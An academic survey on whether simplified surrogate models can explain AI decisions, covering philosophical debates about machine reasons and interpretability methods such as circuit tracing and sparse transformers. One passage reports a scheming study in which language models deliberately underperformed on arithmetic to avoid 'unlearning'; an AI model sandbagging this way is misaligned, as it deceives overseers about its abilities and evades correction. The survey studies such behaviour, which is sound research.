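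The eight decisions don't establish the lender's motivating reasons. It might favour low debt because such applicants usually repay, or because they have room to borrow more later and pay more interest, and both motives fit all eight decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. Few would dispute the assumption that lenders want to be repaid, but the evidence for it comes from knowledge of lenders in general, not from this lender's outputs. The assumption may also be a poor guide to a neural network trained to copy past decisions.

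### What narrows the field

A wider neighbourhood rules out some wrong accounts. If the builder includes everyone who differs from B in up to two facts, the neighbourhood grows from four cases to seven, and "approve whenever income is steady" now gives the wrong decision for one of them. Someone who already assumes that better facts never hurt an applicant needs only that one extra query to identify the lender's rule. For a system with hundreds of features, the builder can't try every combination, so it makes sense to look for cases where the remaining accounts predict different decisions.

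Such cases may not exist in past records. If every past applicant with a guarantor also had low debt, the rule "approve if income is steady and debt is low" would match every recorded decision, so past data could not distinguish it from the lender's rule. The builder can distinguish them with an intervention, by inventing an applicant with a steady income, high debt and a guarantor. The lender approves this applicant, whom the other rule would reject. Hoffman's regressions lacked this kind of evidence because they used profiles in which the scores could vary together. The Meta researchers obtained it by removing one sentence at a time.

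Interventions on inputs still can't separate processes that give the same output for every input. That requires looking inside the system and finding something that bears on the decision. The Meta researchers also compared the open models' attention patterns, which record how strongly a model draws on each part of a text. These were very similar across models, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2 percent of the variation in another's sentence effects. For the toy lender, a record of the program's steps would show whether it ever checked that B had a guarantor.

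## Whether the surrogate's reasons may be ascribed to the original system

A builder who cannot look inside the lender's program does not know whether it ever checked that applicant B had a guarantor. Nobody can look inside a loan officer's head either, yet people routinely explain loan officers' decisions by their reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether machines' decisions may be explained the same way. Suppose a surrogate matches the lender's decisions for applicants similar to A and gives low debt a positive weight. May a clerk tell A that low debt was one of the system's reasons, or was it a reason only in the surrogate?

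### Predicting a machine by its beliefs and desires

The case for ascribing reasons to machines starts with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. One can calculate from physics how its parts will move. One can rely on its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Or one can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett calls this third strategy the intentional stance.

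Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Predicting its next move from electric currents or lines of code would take far too long. But an opponent who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can rank the 20 or 30 legal moves and expect it to play one of the best four. For Dennett, anything that people can usefully predict in this way across many situations has beliefs and desires. He doesn't require any further fact about its internal workings.

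In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explains how a description can be inaccurate and still pick out something real. Suppose a picture has 900 dots in alternating black and white bars, with nine dots in the wrong colour. An exact list of the dots takes 900 binary digits. Describing the bars takes very few, and listing the nine exceptions takes about 90 more, since ten digits can locate one dot among 900. A viewer in a hurry can leave out the exceptions and be wrong about 1 percent of the dots. For Dennett, the bars are a real pattern because they allow a shorter description than the full list. Viewers choose how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and two viewers may settle on different patterns in the same dots without either being mistaken.

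Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour. By the same standard, "approve whenever income is steady" describes a real pattern in the toy lender's decisions, with one exception in eight. The lender's full rule describes another, with no exceptions. So a surrogate could be right about a system even if other accounts of it are also right.

### Zerilli's argument from human practice

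Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, uses the intentional stance to defend simplified explanations. The claim is that people can often assess whether an automated decision is justified if they have an explanation that is phrased in terms of beliefs and desires, or something close to them, and that tracks the system's behaviour. It doesn't have to be complete or follow the system's actual computation. The argument has four steps:

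1. A machine that does a human official's job should meet the same standard as the official. People assess officials' decisions by their stated beliefs and aims, without a full account of what happened in their brains, which are as opaque as neural networks.
2. Such explanations would be good enough even if humans had never used them, because they are short enough to understand and people can check them by making predictions.
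3. Taking the intentional stance towards machine learning systems makes them easier to predict.
4. Existing methods, including LIME, already produce explanations that have roughly this form.

People can learn more from a short explanation than from a detailed one. If a town council banned tall buildings, residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that swayed most members than from published scans of the members' brains taken before the vote. For example, they might learn that the council believed the ban would protect local recreational facilities and wanted to protect them.

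Testing an explanation by its predictions guards against explanations that merely sound good. If the system really acted on the beliefs and aims in an explanation, someone who knows them should be able to forecast its outputs for other inputs clearly better than by guessing. Zerilli asks only that these forecasts be as good as those people can make from human officials' reasons. But prediction alone isn't enough, since a perfect simulation of an official would forecast every decision without making any of them intelligible.

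Zerilli's main example is a neural network that rates prisoners who are up for parole. It has 80 inputs and three hidden layers, and its "beliefs" include the facts about a prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training. Zerilli imagines three such generalisations, each of which classes some prisoners as high-risk and all others as low-risk. Under the first, prisoners are high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale. Under the second, they are high-risk if they have many previous episodes, and under the third, if they are not well-behaved. If these are all the network's beliefs, it will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence rated 7 as low-risk.

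The prediction is easy because all three generalisations agree about this prisoner. But they conflict over a well-behaved 30-year-old with a category 9 offence, who is high-risk by one and low-risk by another. In such a case the list of beliefs gives no prediction without weights or an order of priority, so a usable explanation has to include those too.

To show that a few beliefs can be enough in practice, Zerilli cites Dressel and Farid's study of COMPAS, the American re-arrest software, as finding that age and previous convictions predict its scores. But the study showed that those two facts predict *re-arrest* about as accurately as COMPAS does. Two models that are each right about 65 percent of the time could disagree on up to 70 percent of defendants, if they were never wrong about the same defendant. Zerilli's claim requires fidelity to COMPAS's scores, and equal accuracy is not evidence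 of that.

A better example comes from the paper that introduced LIME, in which Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that used snow to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies. Zerilli phrases this as a belief: snow indicates a wolf, this picture contains snow, so it shows a wolf. Anyone who knows that wolves aren't always found in snow can reject the classifier's reasoning, although the explanation omits nearly everything that the classifier computes.

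### Where tracking behaviour is not enough

A misleading explanation can pass the same test. "The lender believes that people with a steady income repay, and it wants repayment" is brief, has the right form, and predicts seven of the toy lender's eight decisions. A regulator who relied on it to assess B's approval might wrongly accuse the lender of ignoring debt and security. Zerilli claims only that such explanations are *often* sufficient, so this case doesn't refute the claim, but the regulator can't tell from the test that it is one of the exceptions.

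Zerilli also discusses a re-arrest model that uses age and criminal history but not race, much like the system in Rudin's criticism of surrogates. He concedes that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but argues that it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, because it would reflect the correlation between race and the facts that the model uses.

Whether that explanation tracks the model depends on which cases are tested. It may predict well for actual defendants, but it fails if an auditor changes a defendant's race and leaves age and criminal history alone, because the score stays the same. The auditor's test is more useful for deciding whether the model uses race directly, and the cases of actual defendants for finding out who bears the burden of its decisions. Zerilli's standard of predictive accuracy therefore needs a stated neighbourhood,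 which should include the changes relevant to the charge against the system.

Zerilli accepts that some decisions need a deeper explanation, for instance when a system malfunctions or relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of, such as the one behind Lucie's penalty for following fans of French film.

### Whether a system can hide its motives

The reasons people give can mislead because people lie. Zerilli describes a parole officer who stands to benefit from a prisoner's release. An observer who knew everything the officer believed about re-offending would still predict the wrong decision. According to Zerilli, machine learning systems don't have this problem, because they "are not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations".

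This premise no longer holds as a general claim about AI. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, gave language models multiplication problems along with documentation about the consequences of their scores. In one version, the documentation said that high scores would trigger "unlearning", a procedure that removes a skill from a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 99 percent of the problems when the documentation favoured high scores, but only 34 percent when high scores would trigger unlearning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus underperformed this way even when the prompt gave them no goal.

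Zerilli wrote in 2020 about supervised systems, which learn to reproduce labelled examples. The premise remains plausible for those systems, because a credit model that receives only an applicant's data cannot respond to a document about its own future. It no longer holds for a language model that takes over a loan officer's whole job, including writing the letter that gives the reasons for the decision.

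The intentional stance still works fairly well here. "It wants to avoid unlearning" explains the model's behaviour in terms of desires and helps to predict when its performance will drop. But a reader can't assume good faith and take the model's wrong answers for honest mistakes. Apollo found the gap in performance by setting the same kind of problems and varying the stated consequences, and a surrogate's builder would look for it in the same way. A builder whose neighbourhood contained only one version of the documentation would have given the consequences no weight.

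### Reasons for the person who must answer for a decision

While Zerilli has in mind the person who receives a decision, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, are concerned with the person who has to answer for it. They worry about responsibility gaps, in which a system does something wrong and nobody is to blame. They propose leaving the final decision to a human who receives the system's recommendation, but this works only if the human can know what they are doing. For example, someone who flips a light switch and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution.

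In their example, a human resources manager named Herbert uses an accredited hiring system that recommends rejecting April, a Black applicant, because of a hidden bias against Black women. Herbert follows the recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for the discrimination. If an explanation showed him that her race and gender counted against her, he would be responsible. Even an explanation that listed her college, hobbies and postcode might make him suspicious enough to compare her with similar candidates.

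Suppose Herbert has already put April among his top three candidates, but the system has not. Herbert likes her work experience, her grades from Yale, her foreign language skills and her time working abroad. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which, and whatever he decides is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when Herbert already agrees with it, and undermines his responsibility when he disagrees and his own reasons are inconclusive.

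They argue that Herbert needs the system's motivating reasons, because there may be no good reasons for a mistaken output. They drop the requirement of awareness so that a machine can have motivating reasons. On their functional account, a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining the system's output. An explanation may select the few most relevant reasons, as explanations of human decisions do, but it must not include invented ones.

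### What a surrogate would have to contain

Baum and colleagues propose that builders get the reasons for a complex system's recommendations from a local surrogate, a simpler system that should give roughly the same recommendations as the original for similar inputs. Builders should design the surrogate so that people can properly attribute reasons to it. Baum and colleagues regard LIME's output as a starting point. If LIME highlights a giraffe's long neck, for example, someone still has to turn this into the reason that the picture shows an animal with a long neck.

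Herbert also needs to know what role each fact plays. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The bribe might cancel the credit April would otherwise get for Yale, count against her in its own right, or do both. Baum and colleagues point out that "she would have been recommended if her mother had not paid a bribe" is consistent with all three possibilities. Herbert might agree with one role and reject another, since he sees a well-connected family as an asset to the company.

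Some made-up scores show which queries would help. The system recommends applicants who score above zero, and an applicant with neither Yale nor a bribe scores zero.

| Role of the bribe | Yale, no bribe | Yale and bribe | Bribe, but no Yale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the credit for Yale | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Counts against the applicant | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Both | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The counterfactual statement compares only the first two columns of scores, where removing the bribe always turns a rejection into a recommendation. The last column distinguishes a bribe that cancels credit from one that counts against the applicant. A linear surrogate can represent only the middle row exactly, because it cannot make the value of Yale depend on the bribe. Even the full set of scores allows more than one interpretation, since the first row also fits the view that a bribe counts against an applicant only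 if they went to Yale.

Baum and colleagues want an explanation to contain information that actually contributed to the recommendation, but their proposal only requires the surrogate to match the system's recommendations. The cases of B and of Hoffman's clinicians showed that a good match does not establish how a decision-maker reached its recommendations. For systems that have no reasoning process to find, Baum and colleagues suggest interpreting the system's behaviour from the outside. This may be useful, but it is harder to distinguish from making reasons up.

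How much this matters depends on what Herbert wants to know. If the surrogate suggests that people with April's strengths soon leave, he can check this in the company's records. The suggestion helps him choose a candidate even if the system never relied on that pattern. But if he wants to know whether following the recommendation would discriminate against April, he needs the facts that actually determined it, because a plausible substitute would make him more confident without informing him.

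### Graff's reply

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that Zerilli and Baum et al. are both mistaken. Philosophers hold two main kinds of views about what it is to explain an action by someone's reasons, and Graff thinks neither fits a black-box model.

On causal or dispositional views, a motivating reason corresponds to a state that moves the agent to act. The example of the man with a brute disposition to turn on radios showed that not just any such state is enough. The agent must also take the consideration to count in favour of the action, which is a normative attitude. Graff finds it unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude. The toy lender is disposed to approve A and to refuse an otherwise identical applicant with high debt, but nothing in that disposition seems to amount to *taking*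 low debt as a point in favour of lending.

Interpretative views do not require any particular inner state. On these views, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective, so whoever offers the explanation should be able to answer further questions about that perspective accurately. If a loan officer says that low debt mattered, A can ask why, and the officer can reply that people with few other debts have more money left for repayments. A can then ask why repayment matters to the officer. A surrogate that gives low debt a weight of 0.44 contains no answer to either question. Such an explanation also assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable beliefs and concerns, and Graff denies that black-box models do.

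Graff concludes that causal explanations describe these methods better and warns that talk of reasons may create false expectations and make users rely too heavily on a system. Someone who hears that the system "had a reason" may assume it considered the obvious objections.

Baum and colleagues can answer the objection about normative attitudes by pointing to their functional account, which doesn't require any. The dispute is then partly about the word "reason". Herbert needs to know which facts contributed to the system's assessment, in which direction and how strongly, so that he can compare it with his own. The functional account preserves this information, but a good causal explanation would too, without suggesting that the system had a point of view.

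Zerilli answers the objection about concerns by arguing that a system's purpose supplies them. The parole tool's goal is to assign accurate risk scores, which Zerilli admits is rather trivial, but it helps people predict the tool's output. For simple predictors, Graff's position is more convincing, because "it aims at accurate scores" describes what the designers wanted. A network trained on human assessors' past scores would have the same stated purpose but would reproduce the assessors' prejudices.

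*The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends explaining some outputs by a system's own reasons. It starts from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well. Baum and colleagues' earlier paper suggests this might matter because a system that works well across many situations responds to facts that really do favour its recommendations, so its success isn't luck. But a system can also succeed by responding to a correlate of those facts. In Beckers's lending example, a model that approved everyone with a safety deposit box would be responding to the wrong fact, yet it would never approve a customer wrongly as long as only rich savers rented boxes.

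*Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff's 2026 doctoral thesis, argues more broadly that AI systems, now and for the foreseeable future, have no moral reasons because they do not share the human "form of life" (Wittgenstein's term). The thesis accepts, however, that systems may respond well enough to morally important facts in limited domains. A lender's system could then treat applicants properly without having reasons of its own to do so.

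### Reasons that bind and reasons that justify

Zerilli's first step depends on the assumption that human reasons are no better a guide to a decision than a surrogate's. The philosopher Uwe Peters (not the Peters who worked on precedents with Bex and Prakken) disputes this in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. People who give a reason for a decision often regulate their later conduct to fit it. A loan officer who tells A that low debt was decisive has a motive to treat the next applicant with low debt in the same way, and colleagues can complain if the officer doesn't. So even if the stated reason described the officer's thinking poorly at first, it may become more accurate because the officer stated it.

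A surrogate's reasons do not affect the target's later decisions. After the clerk reads A the explanation, the lender's system will process the next application exactly as it would have otherwise. This is a serious objection to the claim of parity, because much of the predictive value of human reasons may come from people's efforts to live up to them.

The lender could make the commitment instead, by promising to approve everyone with a steady income and low debt and to overrule its system whenever a decision conflicts with that promise. The reason would then be binding, as a judge's stated reason is in Horty's model of precedent. But it would be the lender's reason, not the system's, and the lender would have to follow the surrogate even when the surrogate was wrong about the system.

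A surrogate's reasons can still enter a public argument. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies to a critic that explainable AI can provide public justificatory reasons for an opaque system's outputs, and adds that some uncertainty about conclusions remains even in science done entirely by humans. Other people can examine a publicly stated reason on its merits, whether or not the system's later outputs are consistent with it.

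Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen have called surrogate explanations "fool's gold", because users still can't tell what is happening inside the black box and don't get meaningful guidance about how to act. On their view, a surrogate can't supply the motivating reasons behind an output, but normative reasons can still justify a model. A lender might, for example, defend its system without a surrogate by showing that it predicts defaults accurately for people in A's position. But Herbert wanted to know whether the system or his own judgment is right about April, and he can't learn that from the system's general accuracy.

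### Surrogates as idealised models

Some philosophers of science think that a surrogate's explanation need not be either the system's true reasons or mere invention. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher considers the objection that a surrogate only rationalises the target's outputs, because it works in a completely different way from the target. Fleisher replies that scientists learn from idealised models even though these also misrepresent what they model. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. It correctly predicts how the pressure of a thin gas rises as its volume shrinks, but physicists don't infer from this that molecules have no size.

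In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), Andrés Páez similarly compares short rule lists and small decision trees to the toy models that scientists use to understand complicated phenomena. Unlike a scientific toy model, which represents something in the world, a surrogate represents another model. Páez discusses surrogates for a whole system, but the comparison extends to local ones. Páez also holds that an explanation must be true, so a surrogate is better described as providing understanding.

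Fleisher (2023), in *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, counts the tendency of explanation methods to disagree among their biggest problems. Idealisation may also make these conflicts less alarming. Physicists, for example, use one model that treats an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid and another that arranges its particles in shells. The two conflict if read literally, but each explains something the other doesn't. However, physicists know which questions each model is good for, while users of surrogates usually lack that knowledge.

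A defender could excuse any error by calling it an idealisation, so we need a way to tell harmless errors from the others. Emily Sullivan proposes a test in *SIDEs* (2024). Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is no objection, but asks whether the distortions a method introduces can be part of a successful idealisation, of the kind scientists accept, or whether they deceive. Leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations currently fail this test, although Sullivan suggests remedies.

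For applicant B, whether the surrogate's reason may be ascribed to the original system depends on what B asks. The rule "approve whenever income is steady" leaves out the guarantor and the size of the loan. That omission is harmless if B asks which single change would have led to a refusal, but not if B wants to know whether it is safe to release the guarantor and borrow more. If a surrogate comes without a statement of the questions it can answer, people have as much reason to use it for the second question as for the first.

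This view limits which of a surrogate's reasons can be ascribed to the original system. Physicists apply the ideal gas's relation between pressure and volume to real gases, but not its assumption that molecules are point-sized. Someone who builds a surrogate must likewise decide which parts of it to apply to the original system. The claim that high debt would have led to A's refusal is a good candidate, because a single query can confirm it. It is harder to justify the claim that the system weighed low debt against the missing guarantor, because the weighing may exist only in the surrogate.

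### Where the parties differ

Part of the dispute would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Suppose everyone can read the toy lender's code and see that it checks A's debt before approving the loan. Baum and colleagues could call low debt one of the lender's reasons, because it is information that helped determine the output. Graff would call it only a cause, because nothing in the code takes low debt to count in favour of lending. They disagree about what it takes to have a motivating reason, and more queries to the lender would not settle that.

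Zerilli usually agrees with Baum and colleagues, but they differ over what makes an ascribed reason correct. Zerilli requires the reason to predict the system's behaviour, while Baum and colleagues also require the information it cites to have contributed to the output. In the earlier example, the program looks for a guarantor only if debt is high. An explanation of B's approval that cites steady income and the guarantor predicts the lender's decisions as well as one that cites steady income and low debt. The first explanation could pass Zerilli's test, but it fails Baum and colleagues' because the program never looked at B's guarantor.

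Experiments could test other disagreements. Zerilli assumes that a surrogate's reasons predict a system's decisions at least as well as officials' stated reasons predict their own decisions, while Peters gives grounds for expecting people's stated reasons to predict better. Researchers could compare the two sets of reasons on the same kind of decision. They could also test Graff's warning by telling some users "the system's reason was low debt" and others "low debt raised the score", and measuring which group follows more of the system's bad recommendations.

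## Surrogates built from a network's internal features

Queries alone cannot show whether the lender's program ever read the information about applicant B's guarantor. A builder who can see inside a system can fit a surrogate to the computation's intermediate results as well as its output. Most work of this kind is on language models, which output a prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word).

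### Replacing part of a language model

A language model sends a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers for each token separately. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore swap the neurons for more readable parts. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and their procedure has six steps:

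1. They run the original model on a large amount of text and record what goes into and comes out of every MLP.
2. They train a "cross-layer transcoder" to predict the outputs of the MLPs. It consists of up to 30 million units called features, and each feature can contribute to its own layer and all later ones. The training penalizes prediction errors and also penalizes having many features active at once. In the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 features are active per token.
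3. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely.
4. For one prompt, they put the transcoder in place of the MLPs and hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. They also add an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.
5. They trace which features feed which. The strength of a link is the first feature's activity times a weight, and the links into a feature add up to its total input.
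6. They remove the links and features that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20 percent.

The resulting graph is a local surrogate, since it describes the original network's behaviour on one prompt and may be wrong about others. Unlike LIME's list of weights, it includes steps between the input and the output.

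### An exact match that is built in

After step 4, the surrogate's output exactly equals the original's. The error terms would produce an exact match with any features, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. For example, the first linear surrogate for the toy lender gave applicant A a score of 0.75 when the lender's output was 1. Adding an error term of 0.25 makes the match exact, but a surrogate that always outputs 0 would match just as well with an error term of 1.

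Running the replacement without error terms is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues did this for a small 18-layer model and found that the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. To exclude easy cases, they used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but the study used its own prompts, so the two figures aren't comparable.

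The size of the error terms also matters. In one example graph, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61 percent of the influence on the output back through features to the words of the prompt. The rest came from error terms, which nothing in the graph explains. In another case, Claude refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for a password-stealing program. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

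Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap. Asked what year the Second World War ended, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph attributes this choice to a feature for the tokens after "(B)" that is active on the correct answer. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information reached the answer through attention.

### Changing features in the original

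Better evidence comes from changing a feature's activity in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly. The graph has separate paths for the answer's last digit and its rough size. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 feed a "6 plus 9" feature, which favours answers ending in 5. On the other, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 feed a feature for sums near 92, and the two paths together give 95.

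The researchers then reversed the sign of some features' activity in Claude. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path but left the other mostly intact, as the graph predicts. Claude now answered 98, which keeps the right tens digit. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The final 8 would fit Claude having added 9 to itself, but reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

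Tests on larger samples gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original. The researchers also made the same changes in the surrogate and the original and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

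Some of these tests are also easier to pass than they look. With attention fixed, changing one feature will almost certainly reveal its direct link to another, so only the indirect effects test the graph. In the case studies, the researchers usually chose the range of layers where a change had the largest effect, and they often had to push features well past zero to change the output.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses another of Anthropic's interventions. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answers "Austin", but it answers "Sacramento" if researchers replace its features for Texas with features for California. The paper notes that the explanation is primarily about the substitute model and applies to the original only if the substitute is faithful. But the original model itself produced "Sacramento", which is evidence that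 it uses something like the state as an intermediate step.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, reports that several groups have since reproduced many of the original findings. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested one of the best known, that Claude chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. It found the same pattern of intervention effects in small open models but could not find the features for planned words that Anthropic had described. Larger models may have these features, but the result still shows that a successful intervention doesn't establish the whole mechanism.

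### Matching every layer by a different route

A surrogate can work differently from its target even when it is forced to match each layer, though matching makes this harder. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a target that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. A transcoder normally learns the right method, with one feature for positive values and one for negative values of each number. When Olah repeated one list so that it made up 5 percent of the training data, the transcoder also learned a feature for that list. The target doesn't treat the list specially, but the transcoder is penalized for active features, and using one feature in place of three lowers the penalty.

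The memorized list disappeared when a penalty was added for differences in how sensitive the two systems are to small changes in the input. Olah presents the fix as preliminary, and it may not carry over to real language models.

The training of cross-layer transcoders favors shortcuts for a further reason. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests them on a small network whose method is known. The network takes four yes/no inputs and outputs "yes" if the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second combines the results. According to an online account of the experiment, the transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer.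 The penalty favors this shortcut because letting an active first-layer feature write to later layers adds little to the penalty, while activating another feature adds more.

The toy lender could have the same problem. Suppose its program first checks whether an applicant has some security, meaning low debt or a guarantor, and then combines the result with income. A surrogate that maps the three facts directly to the decision would match every output but leave out the step that a loan officer would find most natural.

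The evidence that this happens in real language models is indirect. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders trained to imitate one layer each had fairly even numbers across layers. In Gemma 2, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. Both kinds of transcoder imitate the same model but place its computation in different layers, so at least one must be inaccurate. Nobody knows the true mechanisms in these models, though, so early layers might really do much of the computation.

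### Training a network to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which almost all the weights are zero, instead of imitating an unreadable network. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has few enough connections for a person to follow.

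Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, fixing everything else at its average activity. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Disabling only the small circuits badly impaired the models' performance.

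Another circuit, which closes nested lists, measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that very long lists in new inputs would dilute this signal and cause a mistake. The complete model made that mistake, as did ordinary models of similar capability.

In a sparse model of this kind, the readable network itself makes the prediction, as Rudin recommends, so the model is not a surrogate. But it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

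They therefore also tried using a sparse model as a surrogate. They trained it alongside "bridges", which translate between its internal activity and that of an existing ordinary model before each attention step and MLP. The training pushes hybrids of the two models to match the ordinary model's predictions. To test the link, they gave both models text that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's "type of mark" signal to its value for a single mark. When they translated this change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and two tests on a four-layer model can't show that the approach works for larger ones.

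### Familiar data and new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues warned earlier, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), that a simplified model can match the original on familiar data and still give a false picture of how the original generalizes. They trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code, then simplified the models' internal representations, for example by grouping similar ones together. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of data but less well on inputs that required generalization. Sometimes the original handled the new inputs and its simplified version failed, and sometimes the reverse happened.

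Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found this problem in circuits from sparse models. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". In every example used to extract the circuits, the two names had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by finding the gender of the first name or by picking the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori tested the circuits on sentences with two names of the same gender, where these methods give different answers. The full model was right 81 percent of the time, so it can't have relied on the second name. Yet many of the 77 circuits that did well on the original examples were almost always wrong on the new ones.

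Drori also extracted a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95 percent of the time, although the sensible version of the task needed only about 10 nodes. So removing parts of a network can create an ability as well as reveal one. Drori set the removed parts' activity to zero, while Gao and colleagues set it to an average, which may give more faithful circuits. The criticism applies to how circuits are extracted and leaves open whether sparse training itself is useful.

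Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the same features stay most active when the wording changes slightly. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1. Besides transcoders, they tested sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's activity at one point instead of predicting an MLP's output. The table gives averages over layers.

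| Model | Replacement | Overlap, one synonym | Overlap, whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Low overlap doesn't prove that the features are unfaithful, because the original network may also process the paraphrase differently. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21 percent of the one-synonym paraphrases.

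Ladner and Althoff therefore measured the gap between original and replacement directly. They computed an upper limit on the gap that provably holds throughout a neighbourhood of internal states, including those produced by paraphrases. This is stronger than testing a sample of neighbours, as LIME's users do. In GPT-2, the gap was substantial and grew in later layers. Retraining one sparse autoencoder to keep the gap small lowered the proven limit by about 90 percent, but even then only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to survive a paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff think the remaining instability comes from GPT-2 itself, in which case a faithful surrogate would have to be just as unstable.

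### Neurons as reasons

These methods treat features as parts of a mechanism. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, describe a network's own neurons as reasons, using a formal theory of reasons for belief. They start with a set of situations, such as 1,024 labelled images, and record a neuron's activity in each. This list of numbers is the neuron's reasons vector. They then calculate how strongly the neuron speaks for a proposition, such as "the image shows a 3":

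1. Give every situation a starting probability, usually the same for all.
2. Multiply each probability by *e* to the power of the neuron's activity in that situation, then rescale them so that they add up to 1.
3. Compare the odds that the proposition is true before and after this update.

strength = ½ · log (odds after / odds before)

A positive strength means the neuron is evidence for the proposition, and a negative strength means it is evidence against it. To combine several neurons, one adds their vectors.

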